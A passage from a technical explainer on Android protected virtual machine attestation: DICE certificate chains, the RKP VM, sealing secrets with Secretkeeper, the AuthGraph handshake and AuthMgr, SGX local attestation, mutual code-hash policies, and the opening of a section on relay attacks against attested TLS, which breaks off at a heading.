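Android Open Source Project's *pVM DICE Chain* gives the formula for turning an attestation secret into a key pair:

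(public key, private key) = Ed25519(HKDF-SHA-512(*A*<sub>*n*</sub>))

HKDF-SHA-512 is a key derivation function built on the hash function SHA-512. Ed25519 is a signature scheme that can use any 32-byte string as a private key, so it needs no further random numbers. The last stage written by the phone's maker uses this calculation to get the public key for its certificate, and the first stage of the virtual machine repeats it independently to get the matching private key. If they used different methods, the keys would not match and the chain would break.

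On an Android phone, the maker's part of the chain runs from the ROM to the bootloader. Its last certificate covers the hypervisor and a small program called pvmfw, the protected virtual machine firmware. Android Open Source Project's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* explains that a program on the untrusted host sets up each virtual machine, so the set-up cannot be trusted without checking. The hypervisor therefore loads pvmfw from protected memory and runs it before any other code in the virtual machine, which the host cannot prevent. pvmfw checks the virtual machine's layout and the signature on its operating system, and stops the boot if anything is wrong. Otherwise it adds a certificate for the operating system, normally Microdroid. The operating system then adds one for the plug-in.

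### A worked example

The table below shows a chain with three stages. Its values are invented and far shorter than real ones. It omits the authority, configuration, mode and hidden inputs, which stay the same throughout.

| Stage | Code hash | Attestation secret | Public key | Signer of the stage's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hypervisor and pvmfw | a1f0 | 3b08 | e4d5 | Chip's key |
| 2. Microdroid | 9c42 | 82fa | 6b17 | Stage 1's key, e4d5 |
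| 3. Calendar plug-in | 05be | d719 | f28c | Stage 2's key, 6b17 |

To check the chain, a verifier uses the chip's public key to confirm the certificate containing e4d5, then uses that certificate to confirm the one containing 6b17, and so on to the calendar.

Now suppose Google releases a version of Microdroid that differs by a single byte. After the next boot, the chain looks like this:

| Stage | Code hash | Attestation secret | Public key | Certificate |
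|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hypervisor and pvmfw | a1f0 | 3b08 | e4d5 | Unchanged |
| 2. Microdroid | 9c42 → 41d7 | 82fa → 0ec5 | 6b17 → a93d | New hash and public key; same signing key |
| 3. Calendar plug-in | 05be | d719 → 57b1 | f28c → 2f60 | Same hash; new public key and new signing key |

Altering a stage changes its secret and key and those of every later stage, but not those of earlier stages. The calendar gets a new key even though its code is the same, because its secret depends on Microdroid's.

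A tampered Microdroid could copy the old certificate, which contains 9c42, but could not use it without the private key that matches 6b17. That key comes from the secret 82fa, which stage 1 no longer produces. The tampered Microdroid also could not forge a new certificate, because that requires stage 1's private key. It could write a false hash for the calendar into the third certificate, so the verifier has to check every stage.

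Hashing a large program can be slow. Google's profile allows a stage to measure the root of a hash tree instead. To build the tree, software splits a file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes until a single root hash remains. The system can then check each block against the tree when loading it. These later checks are essential because the boot stage does not read the blocks themselves.

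### Android's two-step attestation

The calendar company's server could in principle check a DICE chain itself, but it would need the public key of every genuine chip and would have to assess the firmware of every phone model. It would also learn a permanent identifier for each user's phone. The Android Open Source Project's *VM Remote Attestation* describes the intermediary that Android uses to avoid these problems.

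The intermediary is a small protected virtual machine called the RKP VM, after Android's Remote Key Provisioning service. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Service VM*, it runs without a full operating system, and a phone runs only one at a time. In the first step of attestation, the RKP VM sends its own DICE chain to a provisioning server, such as Google's. The server looks up the chip's public key in a database of registered devices, checks the chain and issues certificates for the RKP VM's keys. This happens periodically rather than for each request, according to OmniROM, an Android distribution that carries a copy of the code.

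In the second step, the RKP VM attests the calendar's machine:

1. The calendar company's server sends a challenge, which is a nonce of up to 64 bytes.
2. The plug-in passes the challenge to an Android function that requests attestation.
3. The calendar's machine sends the RKP VM a new public key and its DICE chain. It signs this request twice, as OmniROM's *Build client VM CSR and sign the CSR with two keys* shows. One signature uses the last private key in the DICE chain, which links the request to the measured code. The other uses the new private key, which proves that the machine has it.
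4. The RKP VM checks the DICE chain against its own.
5. The RKP VM issues a certificate for the new key. The plug-in sends this to the server, along with the certificates that link it to the provisioning service's root key.

The comparison in step 4 works because both virtual machines are on the same phone. One version of the checking code (Android Open Source Project, 2023) requires the two chains to be identical up to and including pvmfw. The provisioning server has already approved that part, so the RKP VM needs to check only the rest. For now, it accepts only virtual machines that run Microdroid.

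In RFC 9334's terms, the RKP VM acts first as an attester and then as a verifier. The calendar's DICE chain is evidence, and the certificate the RKP VM issues is an attestation result. The plug-in itself presents the result, as in the passport model.

The host carries the messages between the two machines, but the new private key never leaves the calendar's machine. The plug-in can later use that key to authenticate a connection.

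### Stopping impostors

All of this depends on the provisioning server certifying only the real RKP VM. An attacker who controls the host might start a different virtual machine on a genuine phone and send its DICE chain to the server. The chain would have valid signatures and lead back to a registered chip. If the server accepted it, the attacker could issue false certificates for any plug-in.

To prevent this, some certificates in the chain contain a marker. Under the Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL*, the first certificates in the chain may lack the marker, but once it appears, every later certificate must have it, including the last. The phone's maker adds it to the certificates for the early boot stages. pvmfw adds it to the final certificate only when starting the real RKP VM, after checking the signature on the VM's software.

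The impostor's chain therefore has the marker in the maker's certificates but not in the one from pvmfw, so the server rejects it. The attacker's software could use its own key to add another certificate with the marker, but the server would still reject the chain because the certificate from pvmfw would leave a gap between the marked ones.

The final certificate also names the component, and this name determines which keys the server provides. The name "rkp-vm" is for keys that attest virtual machines, and "widevine" is for keys used by Google's video copy protection.

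The Android Open Source Project describes virtual machine attestation as "strongly recommended" from Android 15, so manufacturers can leave it out. On phones without it, an attestation request returns an error. The calendar company would have to refuse those users or accept weaker evidence.

### What the certificate contains

The RKP VM puts its findings in an extension, an extra block of data inside an otherwise standard certificate. The extension has three top-level fields:

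| Field | Content | What the relying party should check |
|---|---|---|
| `attestationChallenge` | The challenge that the plug-in passed on | It matches the one just sent |
| `isVmSecure` | True only if every certificate in the machine's DICE chain is in normal mode | It is true |
| `vmComponents` | A list of the packages that the machine loaded | It includes the expected packages and nothing suspicious |

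The first field shows that the certificate is fresh. DICE certificates cannot show this on their own because a phone has no reliable clock that early in boot. In some formats, they are valid until the year 9999.

The second field summarises the mode of every stage. Google's *Android Profile for DICE* allows normal mode only if the phone enforces verified boot with protection against old versions, accepts only production signing keys, has its debugging features off, and starts from its usual storage. A machine that does not qualify can still receive a certificate, but with the field set to false. A server that checks the signatures but not this field could send appointments to a machine that somebody is debugging.

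The third field is the longest. Android apps come in files called APKs, and parts of the operating system come in files called APEXes. Android Open Source Project's *DICE Specification for guest VM* defines four values for each:

| Value | For an app (APK) | For a system module (APEX) |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | "apk:" and the package name, such as apk:com.example.calendar | "apex:" and the module's name |
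| `securityVersion` | Version code from the app's manifest | Version number from the module's manifest |
| `codeHash` | Root of a SHA-256 hash tree over the whole file | Root hash of the module's file system image |
| `authorityHash` | SHA-512 hash of the signer's certificate | SHA-512 hash of the signer's public key |

Anyone can write an app called com.example.calendar, so the server has to check the authority hash as well as the name. An impostor cannot match that hash without the company's signing key.

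Deciding how strictly to check the code hash is harder. Accepting only a list of exact hashes identifies which build is running, but the company has to extend the list before every update or lock out its own users. If the server accepts any code with the right authority hash and a recent enough version, updates are easy, but someone who has stolen the signing key can easily get malicious code accepted. In both cases, the certificate shows only what code started, and that code may have flaws.

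The list doesn't include the hypervisor, the firmware or the Microdroid kernel. The RKP VM and the provisioning server have already approved those, and the company has to rely on that approval. It cannot, for example, reject one manufacturer's old firmware that the provisioning server still allows.

### Sealing keys and software updates

The calendar plug-in also has to keep appointments while the phone is off. The storage belongs to the host, so the plug-in has to encrypt them. It needs the same encryption key after every restart, and the host must never get that key.

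The attestation secret changes whenever any code or configuration in the chain changes. A verifier needs this, but it makes the secret unsuitable for encrypting stored data. If the calendar encrypted its appointments with a key derived from that secret, the user would lose access to them at the next Microdroid update. The sealing secret leaves out the code and configuration inputs, so all three sealing secrets in the worked example would stay the same when Microdroid changed.

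This stability creates a risk, because any program signed by the right authority and running in the right mode gets the same sealing secret, including an old version with a known flaw. A compromised host could start that old version and use the flaw to read the appointments. Sealing therefore depends on verified boot to reject code that the authority didn't sign, and on some way to reject old versions.

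Up to Android 14, a virtual machine recorded the hash of each package at the machine's first start and afterwards refused to run anything else, which blocked new versions as well as old ones. The Android Open Source Project's *Updatable VM* describes the replacement, available from Android 15. At its first start, the calendar's virtual machine generates a random secret and gives it to Secretkeeper, a service that normally runs in a trusted execution environment outside the host. It also sends a sealing policy, a list of conditions on the DICE chain of any machine that later asks for the secret. The calendar's storage key depends on both this secret and the DICE sealing secret, so an attacker needs both.

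The table shows how this works out for the calendar.

| Event | Can the calendar read its old data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with the same software | Yes | The DICE chain still meets the policy |
| Update from the same developer | Yes | The signer is the same and the version is higher |
| Return to an older version | No | The version is too low |
| Replacement signed by somebody else | No | The authority hash is different |
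| Restart in debug mode | No | The mode is different |
| Second virtual machine with the same software | No | Each machine has its own identifier in the chain |
| Factory reset | No, if the manufacturer follows Android's advice | The hidden input changes |

Secretkeeper raises the minimum version each time an updated machine retrieves its secret. After version 13 has run once, version 12 can no longer open the data, so the user cannot go back to version 12 if version 13 turns out to be faulty.

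The calendar's machine must be sure it is talking to the real Secretkeeper, because the host carries their messages. The Android Open Source Project's *Secretkeeper* explains that the service creates a new key pair at each boot. The bootloader reads the public key before Android starts and puts it where pvmfw can find it. If the host later gives the machine a different key, pvmfw detects the mismatch.

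Phones without Secretkeeper still use the older method, in which pvmfw checks for old versions itself. It skips this check if the host indicates that Secretkeeper will do it. Android Open Source Project's *Include defer_rbp in the hidden input of DICE* points out that a compromised host could falsely indicate this on a phone without Secretkeeper, then start an old, flawed version and steal its secrets. The fix made the host's answer part of the hidden input, so a false answer now produces a different sealing secret, which cannot decrypt anything.

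A plug-in should not encrypt data with the sealing secret directly. The Android Open Source Project recommends deriving separate keys from the secret and destroying it as early as possible. It also provides a function to derive the keys (Android Open Source Project, 2022). The plug-in supplies an identifier, such as "appointments", and gets up to 32 bytes that stay the same for that identifier.

A compromised host can still delete the stored data or replace an encrypted block with an older copy. Microdroid's encrypted storage has no defence against such a replacement, so a cancelled hospital visit might reappear in the calendar. Developers who need to prevent this have to add a separate check.

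### TPM quotes and realm tokens

Most laptops use a different mechanism, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a separate chip or part of the firmware. It has a set of registers that other software cannot overwrite at will. Software can only extend a register with a new measurement:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

During start-up, each stage extends a TPM register with the hash of the next stage. A verifier then sends a nonce, which the TPM signs together with the register values to produce a quote. The verifier also gets a log of the individual measurements and recalculates the register values from it to check that the log is complete.

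Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM depends on other components to supply its measurements. It also keeps its identity when the software changes. *DICE Security Guide*, an online tutorial, contrasts the TPM's permanent endorsement key with DICE keys, which change with the firmware. Altered software on a laptop with a TPM can therefore still get a valid quote, and the verifier has to spot the unfamiliar register value. Under DICE, altered software never receives the old private key. DICE is also cheaper to build into small devices, because it needs little more than a secret in the chip and some read-only code.

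Arm's realms produce a token with two parts. The platform token describes the chip and its firmware. The realm token contains the verifier's challenge, a measurement of the realm's initial contents and any measurements its software added while running. The platform token also includes a hash of the public key that checks the realm token's signature, which links the two parts. Trusted Firmware-A's *Runtime Security Engine (RSE)* describes a unit that supplies the platform token and derives this kind of signing key for other software to use.

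A company that receives a realm token gets the evidence and can apply its own rules to the firmware. With Android's certificate, it gets a result instead, so it has less to check but also less control over which firmware to accept.

### Limiting the tracking of phones

Attestation could easily be used to track people, because the chip's public key is unique, the owner cannot change it, and no other phone can imitate it. If every plug-in sent that key to its developer's server, the calendar company and the shop could compare records and identify customers they share.

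One solution is to put the same attestation key in a large group of phones. A signature then shows that the phone belongs to the group but not which member it is. However, if somebody extracts the key from a single phone, verifiers have to stop trusting the key, and the phones of all the honest owners in the group fail attestation.

Birkholz and colleagues mention a more sophisticated approach called direct anonymous attestation. Each device has its own private key, but its signatures prove only that it belongs to a large set of devices.

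Android has instead provided keys over the internet since version 12, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Remote Key Provisioning*. The phone uses its permanent key only to identify itself to the provisioning server, which then certifies other keys for use with apps. Android's rules forbid public interfaces from exposing the device secret or anything unique derived from it. The calendar company therefore sees the provisioned certificates and the list of packages, but not the DICE chain beneath them. If a provisioned key leaks, the server can replace it without affecting other phones.

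The provisioning server sees the permanent key, so the user has to trust whoever runs it. A provisioned key can also identify a phone that uses it for more than one app. If one RKP VM key signed certificates for both the calendar and the shop, their developers could compare certificates and find that both came from the same phone. Giving each app a different key and replacing the keys often would prevent this.

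The list of packages might also identify a particular phone if the combination of versions is unusual, and an old version shows an attacker which flaws to try. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise attesters to send sensitive evidence only to verifiers they trust, and to ask a verifier for its own attestation first if necessary.

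## How two attested components set up an authenticated channel

A company's server can check what code runs in the calendar plug-in's virtual machine. The agent on the same phone needs a similar check before it trusts the plug-in's appointments, and the plug-in needs to check the agent before sending any. If each runs in its own protected virtual machine, neither can read the other's memory, so they have to exchange messages through the host.

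### The host as messenger

Android programs call one another's functions through Binder. When one program is in a virtual machine, Binder's messages can travel over vsock, a type of connection for traffic between a virtual machine and its host. A vsock address consists of a number for the machine, called a context identifier, and a port number for a program on that machine.

The host controls these connections. According to the Android Open Source Project, protected machines cannot connect directly to each other, and only a system service called VirtualizationService can open a channel to one. While the host is running, it also never gives an old context identifier to a new machine, so nobody can quietly replace the calendar with something else at the same address. These protections fail if an attacker compromises the host, because the attacker could then start a different program, give it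 the calendar's address and answer the agent's calls.

The agent can therefore use a vsock address to send a message, but not to verify who replied. The two machines have to authenticate each other using cryptography that lets them detect interference by the host.

### Building the handshake

A handshake is the opening exchange in which two components check each other and agree on keys. It builds on Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which the agent sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup> and the calendar sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup>. Diffie–Hellman alone fails against a host that replaces both values.

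Signatures stop the host from replacing the values. Assume for now that each side already knows the other's public key. The agent sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup> with its signature on that value, and the calendar does the same with *g*<sup>*b*</sup>. The host cannot sign for either of them, but it can record the agent's message and resend it later. This is of little use to the host unless *a* leaks, for example through a crash report. The host could then impersonate the agent indefinitely, because the old signature remains valid.

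Fresh nonces prevent this. The agent signs *g*<sup>*a*</sup> together with the calendar's nonce, *n*<sub>C</sub>, and the calendar signs *g*<sup>*b*</sup> together with the agent's nonce, *n*<sub>A</sub>.

A subtler attack, identity misbinding, still works. Suppose a malicious plug-in cooperates with a compromised host. When the calendar sends its signed value, the host removes the calendar's name and signature, and the malicious plug-in signs the same value as its own, which it can do without knowing *b*. The calendar and the agent now share a secret that the attacker doesn't have, but the agent identifies the other party as the malicious plug-in. When the calendar sends the hospital appointment, the agent records the malicious plug-in as its owner. The plug-in can later request its records and receive the appointment.

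To prevent this, each side signs the whole exchange:

*T* = (version, agent's identity, calendar's identity, *g*<sup>*a*</sup>, *g*<sup>*b*</sup>, *n*<sub>A</sub>, *n*<sub>C</sub>)

In the attack above, the agent signs a *T* that names the malicious plug-in. Because that name is not the calendar's, the calendar rejects the signature and sends nothing. Signing the version number also prevents a downgrade attack, in which the host edits the opening messages so that both sides fall back to an older, weaker protocol.

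On a phone, neither side can assume it knows the other's public key, because DICE keys change whenever the software does. The host could generate a key pair and present the public key as the calendar's. Each side therefore sends its DICE chain and signs *T* with the private key that matches the last certificate. Only the code that the chain describes has that private key, so the signature provides binding, a cryptographic link between the attestation evidence and one particular connection.

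A malicious plug-in also has a valid chain, which accurately describes its malicious code, so the agent also needs a policy on which measurements to accept. For instance, the policy might require the calendar company's authority hash, normal mode, and version 13 or later.

After the handshake, the two sides derive a separate key from the shared secret to protect messages in each direction. If both directions used the same key, the host could send the agent's own messages back to it, and they would appear to come from the calendar. The sender also numbers its messages, and the receiver accepts only the next number. This lets the receiver detect when the host replays a request to add an appointment or delivers two changes in the wrong order.

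Counters can't reveal that the host dropped the last message, because no later message arrives to show a gap in the numbering. A program that needs to know whether its message got through has to wait for an authenticated reply.

### AuthGraph, step by step

AuthGraph is Android's own protocol for setting up an authenticated channel. The Android Open Source Project's *Define the AIDL interface for AuthGraph key exchange* sets out the messages in detail. The component that starts the exchange is called the source, and the other is called the sink. Each has a secret encryption key that lasts until the next restart and an identity, which is either a DICE chain or a simple signing key.

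The exchange takes four function calls:

1. `create` runs on the source. It generates a new Diffie–Hellman key pair on an elliptic curve called P-256 and a 16-byte nonce. It returns the public key, the nonce, the source's identity and the latest protocol version that the source supports.
2. `init` runs on the sink, which receives those values. It generates a key pair and nonce of its own, computes the shared secret, derives the session keys and a session identifier, and signs the identifier.
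3. `finish` runs on the source. It repeats the same calculations, checks the sink's signature and signs the identifier itself.
4. `authenticationComplete` runs on the sink. It checks the source's signature and marks the session keys as authenticated.

The derivation of the keys does much of the work. Let *Z* be the Diffie–Hellman secret. Each side first computes a salt, a value that goes into the derivation alongside the secret. According to a later clarification by the Android Open Source Project, the salt is a SHA-256 hash:

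salt = SHA-256(source's version, both public keys, both nonces, both certificate chains)

*S* = Extract(*Z*, salt)

Each side then derives three keys from *S*, using a different fixed label for each. The first encrypts messages from source to sink, the second encrypts messages from sink to source, and the third, *K*<sub>MAC</sub>, produces the session identifier:

session identifier = HMAC(*K*<sub>MAC</sub>, sink's nonce ‖ source's nonce)

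HMAC is a message authentication code built from a hash function.

AuthGraph's signatures cover only this identifier, not the whole exchange *T*. They give the same protection because the identifier depends on *S*, and *S* depends on everything in the salt. If the host tries the misbinding attack by swapping the calendar's certificate chain for another, the two sides compute different salts, secrets and identifiers, so the sink's signature fails verification at the source.

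The same mechanism protects the version number the source offers. If the source offers version 3 and the host changes it to 1, the sink puts 1 in its salt and the source puts 3 in its own. The sink's reply also contains a version, but this one is not part of the salt, and the source checks only that it is no higher than the version it offered.

Both sides sign the same identifier, and the signature doesn't record which side made it. A component acting as the sink should therefore refuse a caller that presents the component's own identity. Otherwise an attacker could take the signature that `init` returned and pass it to `authenticationComplete` as the caller's signature.

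Trusted execution environments often have little memory, and AuthGraph lets a component avoid storing session keys. The component encrypts them with its per-boot key and gives the encrypted package, called an arc, to the caller for storage. A caller could later submit an arc from an old session, so the component must still keep a short record of which sessions are unfinished and which keys are valid. The arc format also has an optional sequence number for preventing replays, so the service using the channel decides whether to add message counters.

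Drysdale (2023) explains in *Add (nonsecure) default AuthGraph impl* that a component should normally obtain AuthGraph from the service it wants to talk to, not as a separate system service. This makes it clear whose identity the keys are tied to.

AuthGraph is an internal Android interface that ordinary apps cannot call. The calendar company could copy the protocol because the code is open source, but Android has no ready-made way for plug-ins to run it with each other.

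### Secretkeeper and DICE policies

Secretkeeper, the service that stores secrets for protected machines, uses AuthGraph for every connection. Here, the calendar's machine is the source and Secretkeeper is the sink. The Android Open Source Project's *Merge "Document Secretkeeper public key" into main* requires Secretkeeper to run in an environment more privileged than any of its clients, typically TrustZone.

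The Android Open Source Project specifies that the client identifies itself with its DICE chain and Secretkeeper with its public key for the current boot, which the client checks against the bootloader's copy. Secretkeeper doesn't need to recognise a new client, because anyone may store a secret as long as only the right client can retrieve it.

Each stored secret (32 bytes in Secretkeeper's documentation) has a sealing policy. AuthGraph's published policy format allows two kinds of rule for each certificate in the client's DICE chain. One requires a field to equal a given value, and the other requires a number to be at least a given minimum. The Android Open Source Project's *VmSecret::V2 use OwnedDiceArtifactsWithExplicitKey* shows that Microdroid builds its policy from the authority hash, mode and security version fields.

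The table applies such a policy to the calendar's certificate, with invented values. Version 13 stored the secret.

| Field | Rule | Version 12 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority hash | Equals 7e20 | 7e20, accepted | 7e20, accepted |
| Mode | Equals normal | Normal, accepted | Normal, accepted |
| Security version | At least 13 | 12, refused | 14, accepted |
| Code hash | No rule | Any value | Any value |

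The policy has no rule for the code hash because such a rule would reject every update. It does need to fix the value of the chip's public key at the start of the chain, because an attacker could otherwise make up a chip key and use it to sign a chain of false certificates that satisfied all the other rules.

The security version helps only if the developer raises it. If the calendar company fixes a serious bug but ships the fix under the same version number, the policy cannot distinguish the flawed build from the repaired one.

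When version 14 first retrieves the secret, the policy's minimum version rises to 14. An attacker who wants to exploit a flaw in version 13 must then restore the old policy. The host could try this by replacing Secretkeeper's database with a week-old copy, in which the minimum is still 13. Secretkeeper therefore has to detect both changes to its database and a return to an earlier state.

Secretkeeper's documentation puts denial of service out of scope. A malicious host may be able to delete the database, which would make the calendar's stored appointments unreadable to everyone, including the user. An assistant that stores important data only on the phone should therefore have an encrypted backup.

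AuthGraph also lets a client present an updated policy so that a service replaces keys created for an older version. This is useful after a security fix because the old version may already have leaked its keys.

### AuthMgr

Secretkeeper performs one narrow task, but a protected virtual machine may need several services from the trusted execution environment. AuthMgr, a newer Android component, controls access to these services. The Android Open Source Project's *AuthMgr* describes a protocol that authenticates a client and decides what it may use. Version 1 covers applications in protected virtual machines that call services in TrustZone. The frontend makes the request from the virtual machine, and the backend checks the client.

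In the Android Open Source Project's reference code, the backend first authenticates the protected virtual machine, then authorises a client inside it. Gunasinghe's *Define AuthMgr API for client authorization* defines a record that pairs the last certificate in a client's DICE chain with a policy for that certificate. Several programs in the same virtual machine can then share the evidence for the underlying operating system, with each program adding its own certificate.

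AuthMgr is now part of Android's standard design. The Android Open Source Project's *Security-Related HALs* names it as the standard way to authenticate clients of "Trusted HALs", which are services with a fixed interface that normally run in a trusted execution environment. It lists three:

- `IHwCryptoKey` creates and manages keys, including keys that depend on the client's DICE policy.
- `ISecureStorage` stores files securely.
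- `IDeviceState` reports whether the phone is still in the factory, so that nobody can later load new device identity data.

The first of these would suit the calendar well, because it could encrypt appointments with a key that never enters the calendar's memory. In April 2025, Arbildo added AuthMgr support to the cryptography service and tested it on an emulator (*hwcryptohal*, 2025).

In AuthMgr's first release, in Android 16, a phone can have only one AuthMgr backend, and clients must contact it at a fixed address because they cannot search for services. AuthMgr also handles only connections from a protected virtual machine to the trusted execution environment. It doesn't authenticate the calendar to the agent when both are in virtual machines, so an assistant's developers still have to build that connection themselves.

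### Local attestation on Intel processors

Two components on the same chip don't necessarily need certificates. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in an enclave, a region of memory that the operating system cannot read. One enclave can prove its identity to another through local attestation. If the agent and the calendar were both SGX enclaves, it would work as follows:

1. The calendar tells the agent its own measurement.
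2. The agent gives the processor that measurement and up to 64 bytes of data, such as a hash of its Diffie–Hellman value.
3. The processor writes a report containing the agent's measurement, the identity of its signer and the 64 bytes. It adds a message authentication code that only the calendar can check.
4. The calendar asks the processor for its checking key, recalculates the code and compares the two.

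In simplified form, the processor calculates:

*K*<sub>C</sub> = KDF(chip secret, calendar's measurement)

*t* = MAC(*K*<sub>C</sub>, report)

The processor releases *K*<sub>C</sub> only to an enclave with the calendar's measurement. The host carries the report but cannot alter it or write a new one. The two enclaves then repeat the process in the other direction so that the agent can check the calendar.

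Local attestation needs no certificate authority or internet connection, and it uses message authentication codes, which are much faster to compute than signatures. A valid report also shows that both enclaves are on the same processor. An outside server cannot check the report because it cannot obtain the authentication key. On SGX machines, a special enclave checks the report locally and then signs it so that outside servers can verify it.

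Android's RKP VM does something comparable when it checks that another machine's DICE chain begins the same way as its own. It relies on signatures in the chain rather than a code from the processor. Intel has dropped SGX from its newer laptop chips, so SGX local attestation is now mainly for servers.

### A secret installed in advance

Android uses a much simpler method for some of the components that a phone's maker installs, which share a key for computing message authentication codes. When a user enters a PIN or touches the fingerprint sensor, a secure component checks the PIN or fingerprint and issues a token that confirms the result. The token passes through the host on its way to KeyMint, the service that guards cryptographic keys, so KeyMint uses the shared key to verify that the token is genuine.

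Components in the same secure environment can pass this key to one another directly. Some phones also have a second KeyMint in a separate security chip, which may have no direct link to the trusted execution environment. For these, the Android Open Source Project provides a protocol called `ISharedSecret`. The maker gives each component the same secret, *K*, in advance. At start-up, each component contributes a random value, and a host service called keystore2 distributes the full list. Each component then calculates:

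shared key = KDF(*K*, contribution 1 ‖ contribution 2 ‖ … ‖ contribution *n*)

The host sees all the contributions but cannot calculate the key without *K*. The Android Open Source Project requires a new key at every restart so that old tokens become useless, and forbids the key from leaving the trusted execution environment.

The protocol is fast and works for any number of components, but a component proves only that it has *K*, not what code it is running. Any component with *K* can impersonate all the others. If the phone's maker gave *K* to the shopping plug-in so that it could communicate with the agent, a flaw in the plug-in would let an attacker forge proof that the user had entered her PIN. A shared secret suits a small set of components from a single supplier, but not plug-ins from competing companies.

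### Two programs cannot contain each other's hash

The agent and the calendar each need a policy about the other. The strictest policy would name the exact code hash, and the obvious place to keep it is inside the program, where the host cannot change it. This works in one direction only. Let *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>C</sub> be the rest of the agent's and the calendar's code. Their hashes would have to satisfy both of these equations:

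*h*<sub>A</sub> = H(*P*<sub>A</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>C</sub>)

*h*<sub>C</sub> = H(*P*<sub>C</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>A</sub>)

A developer who inserts the calendar's hash into the agent changes the agent's hash. Inserting the agent's new hash into the calendar then changes the calendar's hash, so the copy in the agent is wrong. With a 256-bit hash function, finding two embedded hashes that are both correct would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts.

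The easiest solution is for each component to identify the other by its signer. The calendar company chooses its signing key before it builds the program, so the agent can contain the hash of that key, and the calendar can contain the hash of the agent supplier's key. Neither hash depends on the finished code. Android's sealing policies work this way but also set a minimum version. The drawback is that each side accepts anything signed with the other company's key. The same problem arises when a server checks only the authority hash and version.

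Another option is to list the hashes of all approved programs in a separate file, called a manifest. Each program then contains only the public key of whoever signs the manifest. DICE can remove the need for a signer because it measures a program's configuration separately from its code, so each machine can load the manifest as configuration. The agent then checks that the calendar's code hash is in the manifest and that the calendar has loaded the same manifest. This avoids a circular dependency because the manifest contains only code hashes and the code does not contain the manifest.

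Android uses a similar arrangement in cars. The Android Open Source Project's *VM identity and attestation* describes a vehicle in which several virtual machines run different functions and must check one another before they form a network. To do this, they need a collection of DICE policies that covers every virtual machine in the vehicle and a trust store that lists the public keys of all the chips that may take part. The carmaker supplies both, according to the project's *vvmconfig and vvmtruststore*.

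The policies can require a minimum security version. The Android Open Source Project's *dice profile* explains that, for the main operating system, this is the date of its last security update. A policy can therefore keep out a machine with a known flaw until somebody updates it. Android Developers' *aaos sdv secure by design* gives the example of a gateway that might otherwise trust a hacked entertainment system because it had the right network address.

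According to the Android Open Source Project's *Mesh status and provisioning*, a remote machine that fails the DICE policies cannot join the car's network when the system is in locked mode, but causes only a warning in unlocked mode. A failed handshake is fatal in both modes. Unlocked mode is convenient during development, but would defeat the purpose of attestation in a car on the road.

A phone maker could write a manifest for the components it ships together, such as the agent, the database and the inference service. Maintaining one for plug-ins would be harder, because somebody would have to approve and distribute a new manifest each time any company updated its plug-in.

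A third party can also make the decision while the system is running. The agent and the calendar would both contain the public key of a verifier, which examines each program's evidence and certifies that program to the other. The verifier can change its list of approved hashes without changing either program. But both companies must trust the verifier, and an assistant that works offline needs a verifier on the phone or a certificate obtained earlier.

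Guoxing Chen and Yinqian Zhang's MAGE lets SGX enclaves use exact hashes without a trusted third party. It relies on the way hash functions such as SHA-256 read their input one block at a time and keep an intermediate state. Anyone who knows the state after the first part of a file, and has the rest of the file, can calculate the hash of the whole file.

MAGE places the same list at the end of every program in a group. The list contains the intermediate state of each program just before the list begins. For the agent and the calendar:

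*L* = (*s*<sub>A</sub>, *s*<sub>C</sub>)

*h*<sub>A</sub> = Continue(*s*<sub>A</sub>, *L*)

*h*<sub>C</sub> = Continue(*s*<sub>C</sub>, *L*)

The states *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>C</sub> depend only on the code before the list, so the developers can calculate them first. To compute the calendar's hash, *h*<sub>C</sub>, the agent takes *s*<sub>C</sub> from its own copy of the list and continues the calculation over that list. The calendar computes *h*<sub>A</sub> in the same way.

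This lets each program check the other exactly, but ties their releases together. An update to the calendar changes *s*<sub>C</sub>, which changes the list and therefore the hash of every program in the group. One developer with several enclaves can rebuild them all at once. A calendar company and a shop that update on their own schedules would do better to rely on signing keys and minimum versions.

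## Relay and diversion attacks on attested connections

Suppose a phone's assistant needs a larger model than the phone can run, so it sends a request mentioning the user's hospital appointment to a company's data centre, where the model runs in a trusted execution environment. The assistant makes two checks before sending the request. It uses TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections, to establish a private connection to whoever is at the other end. It also checks attestation evidence, which shows that a genuine protected machine is running the approved software. Both checks can succeed even when the connection ends at an attacker's computer and the evidence comes from a different machine.

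AuthGraph avoids this by having each component sign a value that depends on the whole exchange. TLS has no standard place for attestation evidence, so designers have added it in several ways, collectively called attested TLS. The security of each design depends on what links the evidence to the connection.

### Before, during or after the handshake

A handshake in TLS 1.3, the current version, runs as follows:

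1. *ClientHello*: the client sends a nonce and *g*<sup>*x*</sup>.
2. *ServerHello*: the server sends a nonce and *g*<sup>*y*</sup>. Both sides compute *g*<sup>*xy*</sup> and encrypt everything after this point.
3. *Certificate*: the server sends a certificate with its public key.
4. *CertificateVerify*: the server signs all the messages so far with the matching private key.
5. *Finished*: the server, then the client, sends a code confirming that it saw the same messages.

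The keys that encrypt the user's data depend on every message up to the server's Finished.

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) sorts designs by when the server's machine signs the evidence. Sardar has led most of the recent work on relay and diversion attacks on attested connections.

| Evidence signed | What it can refer to | What usually has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | A public key that the server will use later | Software above TLS, and the authority that issues certificates |
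| During the handshake | The client's nonce, a public key and secrets from the two Hello messages | TLS itself, and software above it |
| After the handshake | The keys that encrypt the user's data | Software above TLS |

Intel's RA-TLS signs evidence before the handshake and puts it in the server's certificate. The same evidence can serve many connections, which reduces overhead, but the client cannot tell whether it is fresh. Sardar (2025) adds that such evidence does not cover the software's integrity at runtime.

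If the server signs the evidence during the handshake, the client can send a fresh nonce in its ClientHello and get the evidence back in the Certificate message, which avoids an extra round trip. In 2024 Sardar recommended this approach for its expected security and its speed compared with attestation after the handshake. The later analyses reversed that recommendation.

### Diversion

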